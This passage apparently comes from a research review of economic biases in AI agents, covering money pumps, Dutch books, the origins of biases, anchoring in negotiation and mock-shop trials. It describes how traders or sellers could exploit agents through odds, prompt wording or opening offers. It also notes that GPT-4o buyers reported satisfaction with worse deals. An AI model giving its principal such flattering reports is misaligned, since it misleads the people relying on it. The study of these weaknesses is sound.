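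Within one wording, the models were mostly consistent. All 12 favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The older models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop often missed a 1 percent discount, but two bare numbers are easier to compare than a page of listings. Buchanan and Foster also checked triples of portfolios in which two choices implied a third. Four models were transitive every time, and the lowest score in their results table was 85.7 percent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. (Their text gives the minimum as 95.7 percent, which overlooks Haiku.)

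These transitivity scores probably understate how often a counterparty could produce a cycle. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for cycles, which removes contradictions caused by the order. This is sensible for measuring preferences, but a real counterparty can choose the order. Among the open models, position alone decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of choices between portfolios that the formula valued equally. Buchanan and Foster estimate that for Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth an average of about 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return, or about 14 points when the model explained its reasoning before answering.

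Reasoning may still help with other contradictions. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but substantially fewer in models that used more reasoning.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes contradict itself even if it has a single underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such noise could explain all of a model's contradictions. Seven open models compared every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, potential victims of a self-driving car, US cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). The models compared each pair repeatedly, under four prompts and in both orders.

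Suppose a model has one ranking and its choices vary only through independent random noise. If it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps. Chawla and colleagues simulated how often noise alone would break this rule. Every model broke it more often than that on every dataset they report, even with the prompt and order held fixed. The main text gives p < 0.01 for all combinations of model and dataset, while the appendix gives p ≤ 0.05 for all, with most reaching 0.001.

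This is strong evidence against a single ranking with simple noise, but weaker evidence of cycles that a trader could exploit. A model that picked A over C 75 percent of the time in the example would break the rule and still prefer A to C. Some violations were also tiny, such as those of Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which exceeded noise by about 0.02 percentage points on average. None of the items was something an agent would buy.

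Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them for each answer. If it uses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so its most frequent choices form a cycle even though every ranking is consistent. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. But for Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on three of the four datasets, even though the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking there. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from a more complicated kind of noise.

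### Consistent choices that harm the principal

An agent that spends the whole grocery budget on one brand of coffee every week satisfies GARP, because its choices fit a utility function in which only that coffee has value. But it buys no food for the person it shops for. The brand's owner can also profit from the agent by raising the price, without needing a cycle of inconsistent choices. A steady preference may even be easier to exploit than an erratic one, because the seller can predict what the agent will do.

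Buchanan and Foster's training experiment shows that consistent choices are weak evidence of whose interests a model serves. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to be clearly risk-averse. The first copy's choices were transitive in every triple and the second's in 95.8 percent, though the two would suit very different investors.

### From contradictions to a working pump

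Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observe that traders could use money pumps to exploit models' intransitive preferences. A search found no study in which someone ran such a pump against a language model and collected real money.

The closest experiment uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money for one side whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns. One model gave a 40 percent chance that the next day's return would fall in a range just below zero, a 38.33 percent chance for a range just above zero, and an 81.67 percent chance that it would fall in either. At these odds, a trader can buy from the model a bet that pays $1 on each of the two narrow ranges, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell it a bet that pays $1 on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts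 cancel, leaving the trader with a certain profit of about 3 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed far less, so a principal who checks only an agent's forecasting record could miss how exploitable it is. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. No money changed hands, and Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of incoherence.

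The loss also depends on how much the agent may stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test, because a trader who finds one can multiply the profit by raising all the stakes. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a limit on the guaranteed loss of a bettor that cannot lose more than it owns. Let D be the largest gap between the probability a model gives an event now and the probability it should expect to give after seeing new evidence. The guaranteed loss from a series of bets that each look fair to the model is at most D/(1 + D) of its wealth. For a gap of 25 percentage points, the limit is 20 percent.

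Random variation is a further obstacle to a money pump, because the agent may refuse a swap that it usually accepts. This slows a trader who can repeat the offer, but does not necessarily stop them. With the three rankings above, each offer would succeed two-thirds of the time if the agent drew a new ranking for every trade. If it kept one ranking for the whole conversation, it would make at most two swaps before refusing, and would end up with the item it liked best.

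Memory could protect the agent in a similar way, since an agent that can see its earlier trades may notice that it is about to buy back something it has just sold. An agent that starts every session afresh would not have this protection. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, as did Andrews and Sarkar in their main experiment, so neither study tested whether memory helps.

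The agent must also be willing to pay for each swap. Buchanan and Foster found that position effects changed choices mainly between options that the models valued almost equally, and an agent would presumably pay little to switch between those. A trader might then earn only a few cents per round and need many rounds to make the pump worthwhile.

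## Experiments on where the biases come from

Position effects and other biases may disappear from the next generation of models or last for years, depending on what causes them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists three causes: the human-written text that models learn from, later training on people's judgments, and the network's architecture.

If the biases come from the training text, models from different companies should share them, because the companies use much the same books and websites. A model that learns this text better may also be more biased. If they come from human feedback, they should vary with each company's methods, and a company could reduce them by changing those methods. If they come from the architecture, almost every model should have them whatever its training data, until someone changes the design or finds training that counteracts them.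 A seller would profit most from a shared bias, because the same trick would work on every shopping agent.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on sample requests with good answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To trace a bias, an experimenter changes one stage and keeps the others the same.

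### Before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on the decoy effect, the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) and belief bias (calling an argument valid because its conclusion is believable). In one certainty test, the model first chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. It then chooses between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. If u is its utility function and winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the $4,000 gamble in the first pair implies

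0.20·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80·u(4,000) > u(3,000), so a consistent person would choose the $4,000 gamble again. But people often switch to the sure $3,000.

The bias score is the share of answers that pick the target option when the trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent. For the certainty effect, the score was 0.00 in the original GPT-3, 0.24 in a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 in one also trained on human feedback. Tuning raised it from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 in Google's T5. It also increased belief bias in all three model families. The decoy results were mixed. T5's score rose with tuning from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy was meant to promote the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it was meant to promote the more expensive one.

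A score near zero does not prove that a base model lacks a bias, because a model that does not understand the question and picks at random would also score near zero.

### Swapping the tuning data

If tuning data caused the biases, different base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two base models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B. They tuned each model separately on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and on Tulu-2, largely conversations with an assistant. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

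Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data. A silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates its members, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0 none. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random. Even the highest score is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. The direction of individual biases also tended to follow the base. The developers' own tuning had raised T5's certainty score to 0.17 and lowered OLMo's to −0.13, and most models kept the direction of their base after the swap. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned also grouped by base.

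T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of those two differences. The swapped data consisted of instructions and answers, not human ratings, so the experiment did not test the effect of human feedback.

A bias could come from pretraining and still show up only after tuning. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In chat format, four of six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which base models handle better, the base models often followed the hint, and tuning significantly reduced this in four of the six. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, the Llama 3.1 8B base model followed hints in chat format at least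 as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. In the 2023 comparison, tuning may therefore have brought out a tendency that the base models already had. But Gupta and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice knowledge questions, and a shopping agent's preference for one product over another may work differently.

### The human-feedback conjecture

Bini and colleagues suspected, without testing either idea, that human feedback helped make the preferences of larger and newer models more human-like, and that more data and computing power made the models' beliefs more rational.

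The conjecture about feedback is plausible because the people who rate answers are biased. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, the reward model learns from biased ratings as if they were sound, and the language model learns from the reward model. On two datasets designed to elicit biased ratings, giving less weight to suspect ratings reduced this effect, even when they made up a large part of the data. So biased ratings can make a model biased, but this does not establish that commercial models acquired their biases that way.

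Comparisons of base and tuned models give the conjecture some support. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), tuned models predicted people's choices between lotteries better than their base versions did, by 2.2 wins to 1. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base versions predicted better, by 9.7 wins to 1. The paper's explanation is that tuning teaches a model what people approve of, which differs from what they do once a game has a history. This evidence is indirect, because the models were predicting people's choices rather than making their own.

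The most direct evidence goes against the conjecture. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested saved versions of the open model Olmo 3 from each stage of tuning and found that neither preference training nor reinforcement learning systematically affected its risky choices. Training in mathematical reasoning did affect such choices. The conversational version of Qwen 2.5 7B was much further from maximizing expected payoff than the version trained for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suspect that conversational and reasoning models start to differ in the first stage of tuning, when they learn from sample answers. However, they used only three pairs of gambles, and they counted ordinary risk aversion as a departure from rationality.

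Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a bias without human raters. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. The effect of misleading hints on the models' answers grew in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### Copying what people do

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied the role of text by describing human behavior in the prompt and checking whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copied it. In their first study, where people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies, the models followed the human preference in 37.5 percent of runs when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, and in 17 percent when it halved the expected payoff.

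The second study removed the evidence of a preference. The models read, for example, that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for Tenits in every written answer. This result is the main support for the claim in the title, *Mimicry Without Understanding*. But the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", which gives a reader reason to look for a preference, so the inference had some basis.

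In the third study, the models read about an invented experiment and then decided whether to accept coin flips that paid $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion by λ, roughly the gain divided by the largest loss a model would accept. GPT-4o's λ was about 1.24 after it read that people were loss-averse and 1.07 after it read that they sought gains. For Qwen, the figures were 1.74 and about 0.93. Changing the number of participants in the experiment from 10,583 to 43 made no significant difference. A careful reader would have given the smaller experiment less weight, so this is better evidence of shallow copying than the results with currencies are.

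The last study used real research papers. GPT-4o's loss aversion (λ) was 1.09 with no paper. It was 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a review that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers describing a bias can make models more biased, even when the papers call it a bias. However, the models were told to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions.

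All four studies changed what the models read just before answering, not what they had learned in training. They therefore make it more plausible that models pick up biases from text, but do not show that this happened. They also suggest that any seller could try to influence a model by writing on the product page that most customers prefer the expensive version. Having the agent make related choices together may be one defense. When GPT-4o judged all the coin flips at once, the reported human behavior affected its choice only on the flip with equal gains and losses, where copying people did not lower its expected winnings.

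### Finding a bias inside the model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for biases in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their benchmark has four families of bias:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgment | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate |
| Information processing | The order of two products decides which one wins |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in the evidence |
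| Response | The first answer in a survey gets chosen too often |

GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B showed bias in all four. In the information-processing tests, the order of presentation determined 30 to 66 percent of their choices.

Huang and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Llama and Qwen. The first probes were right more than 99 percent of the time, but they had only learned to detect whether the prompt contained a warning against bias. In a second version, the two types of prompt gave advice in the same form, one encouraging the mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. Accuracy averaged 97.8 percent, but the probes may have detected the difference in advice instead of a bias in the model's reasoning.

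To change the behavior, Huang and colleagues replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − αv,

where v is the average difference between activations under the two prompts and α sets the strength of the change. This technique, called steering, reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19 points when the steering targeted judgment biases and 10.8 when it targeted information processing, but about one point or less for the other two families. A shopping agent that resists anchoring but has become much worse at other tasks could easily cost its principal more than the anchoring did.

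Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. Directions learned for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. These results undermine the idea that the probes had located particular biases. Huang and colleagues suggest that judgment and information-processing biases are deeply rooted and that the other two families come from later training. They tested no base models, so they could not check when any of the biases arose.

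### How attention can favor a position

Position effects may come from a model's architecture, even without biased training text or raters. Almost all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every word with information from other words. A rule called the causal mask lets each word draw only on itself and the words before it.

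Suppose there are three words and each one gives equal weight to everything it can see. After one layer, the third word is an equal mix of all three. But the second word is by then half made up of the first, and the first still contains only itself. When the third word mixes them again in the next layer, the first word's share is

⅓·1 + ⅓·½ + ⅓·⅓ = 11/18,

or 61 percent. The second word's share is 28 percent and the third's is 11 percent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version for networks made only of attention layers. The share of the word at position j, for any j after the first, is at most

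C·(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

after t layers, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. It shrinks towards zero as layers are added, leaving the first word with nearly all the weight. Positional encodings, which tell the model how far apart words are, work against this by favoring nearby words. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on data in which the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere. The networks still favored early positions, and deeper ones did so more.

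Full-sized models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the analysis, which carry each word's own content forward from layer to layer. With these connections, the first word does not necessarily dominate, and influence often follows a U shape, higher at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found this U shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks before any training, and ordinary pretraining did not remove it.

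Training data seems to matter too. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, the U appeared only when the training answers were concentrated at both ends. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the whole pattern to the training tasks, some of which require recalling information from far back and others only the most recent items. Training is probably not the only cause, since Chowdhury's untrained networks also show the U, but it could still strengthen or weaken the bias that the architecture produces.

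### Weighing the explanations

The results of the swapping experiment fit well with the idea that the biases come from pretraining text. But if models simply absorbed human biases from that text, their biases should all be in the same direction as people's, and OLMo's certainty effect was in the opposite direction after tuning. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested were also more sensitive to framing than the 360 people who faced the same choices. This may be because a model that always gives the majority's answer looks more biased than a population in which a large minority disagrees.

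Human feedback cannot explain why base models follow misleading hints, or why the certainty effect appeared in models tuned only on instructions. It may still have strengthened some biases. The increase from 0.24 to 0.67 between two versions in the GPT-3 family suggests this, although OpenAI may have changed other things between them too.

The transformer architecture does not obviously explain loss aversion, or framing effects that persist when the options stay in the same order. It does not fully explain position effects either, because they also occur in short questions with two options, where there is no long middle section to overlook. Ge and colleagues also found that the order of the gambles had almost no effect on reasoning models but did affect conversational models. Both kinds are transformers, so training can evidently overcome much of the effect, at least in short questions, which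 are easier than the long pages of listings a shopping agent reads.

Whether models share a bias seems to depend more on how they were trained than on which company trained them. In Ge and colleagues' tests, the choices of reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek correlated above 0.8 with each other, and so did the choices of conversational models. A seller who finds wording that sways one conversational model can therefore expect it to sway others, but it may not work on a reasoning model.

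To isolate the effect of text, researchers would have to pretrain copies of the same architecture on different text and then tune every copy identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this for their 2025 study and rejected it as too expensive. Small models would cost less to train, but they might not show the biases that matter in the large models people use for shopping.

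## Bargaining experiments

Bargaining experiments supply the counterparty that questionnaires lack, because a dollar added to the price costs the buyer exactly what the seller gains. In the standard game, the seller has a reserve price v_s, the lowest price worth accepting, and the buyer has a value v_b, the highest price worth paying. They take turns making offers until one of them accepts, and if they run out of rounds there is no sale. Any price p between v_s and v_b leaves both better off, and the normalized price

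(p − v_s)/(v_b − v_s)

shows how they split the gain. It is 0 if the buyer gets all of it and 1 if the seller does. If the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $60, a price of $55 gives 0.75, so the seller gets three quarters of the $20.

A buyer who agrees to a price above 1 violates dominance, since walking away would be better. There is no single rational price between 0 and 1, because the split can depend on how patient each side is and what it knows. Researchers therefore look for factors that change the price but shouldn't. They have focused most on the opening offer, which may act as an anchor, as irrelevant numbers did in the questionnaires.

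### One apartment, two opening prices

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online classified ads. For one apartment, the seller's target price was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. With no special instructions, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled with a GPT-4o buyer at $2,150. When the experimenters told the seller to start above its target, it opened $200 higher, at $2,750, and the two settled $300 higher, at $2,450.

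The agents had only target prices, so Takenami and colleagues assigned reserve prices afterwards to score the deals. For the apartment, these work out to $1,836 for the seller and $2,244 for the buyer, which gives a normalized price of about 0.77 in the first negotiation and 1.5 in the second. The buyer in the second negotiation paid more than its reserve price, but it had not been given a limit when it negotiated.

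The averages over 322 negotiations per condition show the same effect as the two conversations, which alone could differ by chance. In the table, a buyer scores 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the assigned maximum.

| Model on both sides | No instructions | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
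| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

Opening high raised the average price by 26 to 44 percent of the gap between the two targets, which on the apartment would be about $264 to $450. Warning the buyer about the tactic removed half of the effect for Qwen 2.5 but only about a sixth for GPT-4o. These averages weight all items equally regardless of the gap, so a $1 shift on a stool with targets of $15 and $13 counts as much as a $510 shift on the apartment.

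GPT-4o buyers rated their satisfaction slightly higher when the seller had opened high, despite getting a worse deal, perhaps because talking the seller down from a higher number looked like a success. A principal who asks the agent how the negotiation went may therefore get a favorable report on a bad deal.

Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models as buyers. QwQ, which is built on Qwen 2.5, lost 0.26 points to the high opening, compared with 0.41 for Qwen 2.5, and lost nothing when warned. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40 points without a warning, about as much as GPT-4o, and resisted only when warned. In one example where both buyers had been warned, the seller opened at $2,850 for the same apartment, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950. Part of that $450 difference is probably better haggling, because o1 also paid less than GPT-4o when the seller had no instructions. That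 average difference would be about $180 on this apartment.

### Openings and final prices in newer models

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested whether the leading models of late 2025 still anchored. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against themselves, with the seller's reserve price drawn at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the normalized opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, from 0 to 1 did not weaken the correlation, which went from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini and from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude.

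These correlations probably overstate the anchoring, because Ríos and colleagues scaled the opening and final prices by the same two valuations. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every game ends at 45. With valuations of 20 and 60, the normalized prices are 0.75 and 0.625. With valuations of 40 and 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The normalized prices rise and fall together even though the actual prices never change. Most final prices were close to the opening price, which is more informative than the correlations because it means that the buyers won few concessions.

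The sellers tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, whatever their reserve price. Ríos and colleagues call this semantic anchoring. A buyer who knows about it can predict the first offer, and a seller with unusually high or low costs opens at a price that only slightly reflects them.

### What an opening offer can reveal

The main objection to reading these results as bias is that an opening offer can carry real information. A seller with a reserve price of $38 will usually ask for more than one with a reserve price of $22. A buyer who infers a high reserve price from a high opening offer, and so offers more, is following Bayes' rule. The opening offer would then predict the final price without any anchoring. In some bargaining models, rational players always accept the first offer, so the opening and final prices are identical.

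*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures how closely final terms track opening terms in a supply-chain game. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 1,080 negotiations with the buyer opening and 1,080 with the seller opening. The table shows the correlation between the opening and final terms.

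| Term and who opened | All buyers | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, buyer opened | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Payment, buyer opened | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Quantity, seller opened | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Payment, seller opened | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

The correlation of 0.911 between opening and final quantities probably overstates anchoring, because expected demand ought to affect both. Buyers expecting high demand opened at 77.8 units on average, and those expecting low demand opened at 41.6. Among buyers with the same expected demand, the correlation for quantity drops to about a third while the correlation for payment remains above 0.6, so final payments follow the opening offer more closely than final quantities do.

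The results when the seller opened are harder to explain as learning. Both sides knew the seller's cost, the resale price and how much each of them lost by delay, so the seller had no private facts to reveal. Payments still correlated with its opening, at 0.725 and 0.478. But these figures combine nine models and four levels of patience, and differences in either could affect both the opening and the final payment. For example, some models may both open high and hold out for more, which would produce a correlation even if the opening itself had no effect.

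### Designing an uninformative anchor

To rule out learning from the opening price, an experimenter would have to draw that price at random and tell the buyer so, or tell the buyer the seller's reserve price. The seller's later offers would also have to be the same whatever the opening price was, because a seller who starts high may concede less. A rational buyer would then pay the same on average after a high opening price as after a low one, and any difference would be due to anchoring.

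Concessions after the opening offer can greatly affect the final price. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), buyers opened at almost the same price in English and Korean, but the average normalized price was 0.513 in the English deals and 0.263 in the Korean ones. In Korean, sellers conceded more and buyers conceded less. Language also affected which negotiations ended in a deal, so the two averages cover somewhat different cases.

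None of the experiments here meets all the requirements, but several meet some. Takenami and colleagues instructed the seller to open at different prices while keeping the items and targets fixed, and in one condition they warned the buyer. The warned buyers had good reason to discount the first price, so the remaining effect is fairly strong evidence of anchoring. But the seller chose its own later offers, and the instruction may have made it bargain harder throughout.

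In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and randomly assigned how much each side cared about each term. In 123 sedan negotiations, the final price closely followed the opening price but depended only weakly on how much the seller cared about money. This suggests that the opening price did not predict the final one merely by reflecting the seller's preference. Requiring the agents to state what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

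*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two copies of a model bargained over groceries by naming prices simultaneously for up to six rounds. Once the bid reached the ask, they traded at the midpoint. In some runs, one side knew both limits (the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept), while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. The uninformed side got 58 to 70 percent of the gain from trade in all five models, whether it was buying or selling, although theory predicts that the informed side should get most of it. For example, if a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, a buyer who knew both limits would pay $1.68 at the average split for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

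About two thirds of the uninformed agents made a first offer beyond their opponent's true limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew everything. The informed side could learn nothing about reserve prices from such an offer, though it could still take it as a sign of a stubborn opponent. But anchoring cannot explain the whole result, because the informed agents' first offers, made before they saw any from the other side, were already softer than usual by 0.06 to 0.08 of the total gain. By the last offer the difference was 0.13 to 0.21, so roughly two fifths of the final difference was there from the start. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows a deal is possible settles for one instead of pressing its advantage.

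An extreme opening also carried little risk of losing the deal. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports an experiment with people in which aggressive openings improved the terms of a deal but made reaching one less likely. The models in the grocery experiment, however, reached a deal at least 97.5 percent of the time in every condition. A counterparty facing such an agent has little reason to start with a reasonable price.

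### Moving first

If the first number pulls the final price towards it, a buyer should gain by naming a price before the seller does. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) tested this in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets, with three older Google models as buyers of a camera.

| Buyer | Seller opened at $550 | Seller opened at $520 | Buyer opened |
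|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller's opening price was $30 higher, all three models paid $5 to $15 more on average. Two paid even less when they made the first offer than after the seller's lower opening, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more. One possible reason is that a buyer that opens with a generous offer anchors the negotiation against itself. Weak buyers may also fail to stick to their first offer. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal.

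In the supply-chain game, moving first made almost no difference to buyers, who got 54.1 percent of the gain when they made the opening offer and 52.8 percent when they did not. An opening offer can therefore be closely linked to the final terms without helping the side that makes it, for instance if that side asks for too little.

Patience mattered far more. When the seller lost much more from delay than the buyer, the buyer's share of the gain was about 91 percent in the rational benchmark but 71 percent with the models. With the roles reversed, the buyer's share was about 13 percent in the benchmark and 40 percent with the models. This tendency towards an even split helps whichever side loses more from delay and hurts a principal who can wait.

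### Stronger models against weaker ones

Most of these experiments paired a model with itself, but in a real market the two sides may use different models. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows average profits per contract.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
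| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |

Using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 would cost a firm $246 per contract when selling to a GPT-5.2 buyer, but only $45 when buying from a GPT-5.2 seller. As a seller, GPT-5.2 also took an average of 0.43 more rounds to agree than GPT-5-mini, which suggests that it earned more by holding out.

When models from different companies bargain, their general ability is a poor guide to which one wins. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's strongest model in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the gain against the top models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller was not clear when it bargained with a copy of itself. The buyer got 91 percent, which could have meant either a very tough buyer or a very soft seller. The matches against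 other models point mainly to a soft seller. A firm could therefore choose badly if it picks a negotiating agent by general test scores or by how the model bargains with itself.

Ríos and colleagues found a wider gap in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini. The original version of the game divides 100. Gemini also did better than other proposers, so the advantage of proposing does not explain the whole result. GPT-4.1 mini also did worst in their buying and selling game, although it scores close to the full GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

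*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares nine language models by having each negotiate against the same four programmed opponents. This avoids the ambiguity of self-play, but a model that does well against fixed programs may still do badly against another language model that adapts to it.

Instructions can give one side an advantage even when both sides use the same model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations against each other. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while those with dominant instructions got more.

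The weakest models sometimes agreed to deals that were worse than no deal. In the supply-chain game, one side accepted an expected loss in 36.2 percent of the agreements between GPT-4o-mini agents, although the agents had instructions to refuse such terms. One buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units with an expected resale revenue of about $2,161. Reasoning models almost never agreed to such contracts.

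Training can produce the same kind of loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller and paired it with an untrained copy as the buyer. In the more aggressive of two versions, the average normalized price rose by 0.47 to above 1, so the buyer typically paid more than the limit in its instructions. A separate program that blocks any price above the buyer's limit would prevent such losses, but it would not help a buyer who stays within the limit and pays $1.68 for rice that the seller would have sold for $1.

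## Randomised trials of AI shopping agents

Most online shopping involves no bargaining. An agent picks from a page of products with posted prices, so a seller or platform that wants to influence the choice has to do it through the order of the products, the badges beside them and the wording of the listings. Researchers measure this influence by building a shop, changing its pages at random and recording what the agents buy. Visa's trial instead measured whether agents found a product that met the shopper's needs. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest on that test, according to Roberts, but an agent could do well on it and still favor whichever seller was at the top of the page.

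### The ACES experiment

The dominance tests with slightly discounted listings took place in a mock shop called ACES. An agent there searches for a product such as a stapler, receives a screenshot showing two rows of four listings, explains its reasoning and chooses one to buy. It cannot open product pages. Allouah and colleagues stocked the shop with real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

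The main experiment used 500 versions of the page for each category. Each version listed the products in a random order and changed every price, rating and review count by a random amount. Most prices moved by less than a third. Some listings also got a "Sponsored" badge, one got an "Overall Pick" badge, and one got a notice that only a few items were left. Because the order was random, a tendency to buy from the top row must come from the row itself.

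They then fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model that turns each option's estimated utility into the probability that the agent chooses it. The utility of listing j on page i is

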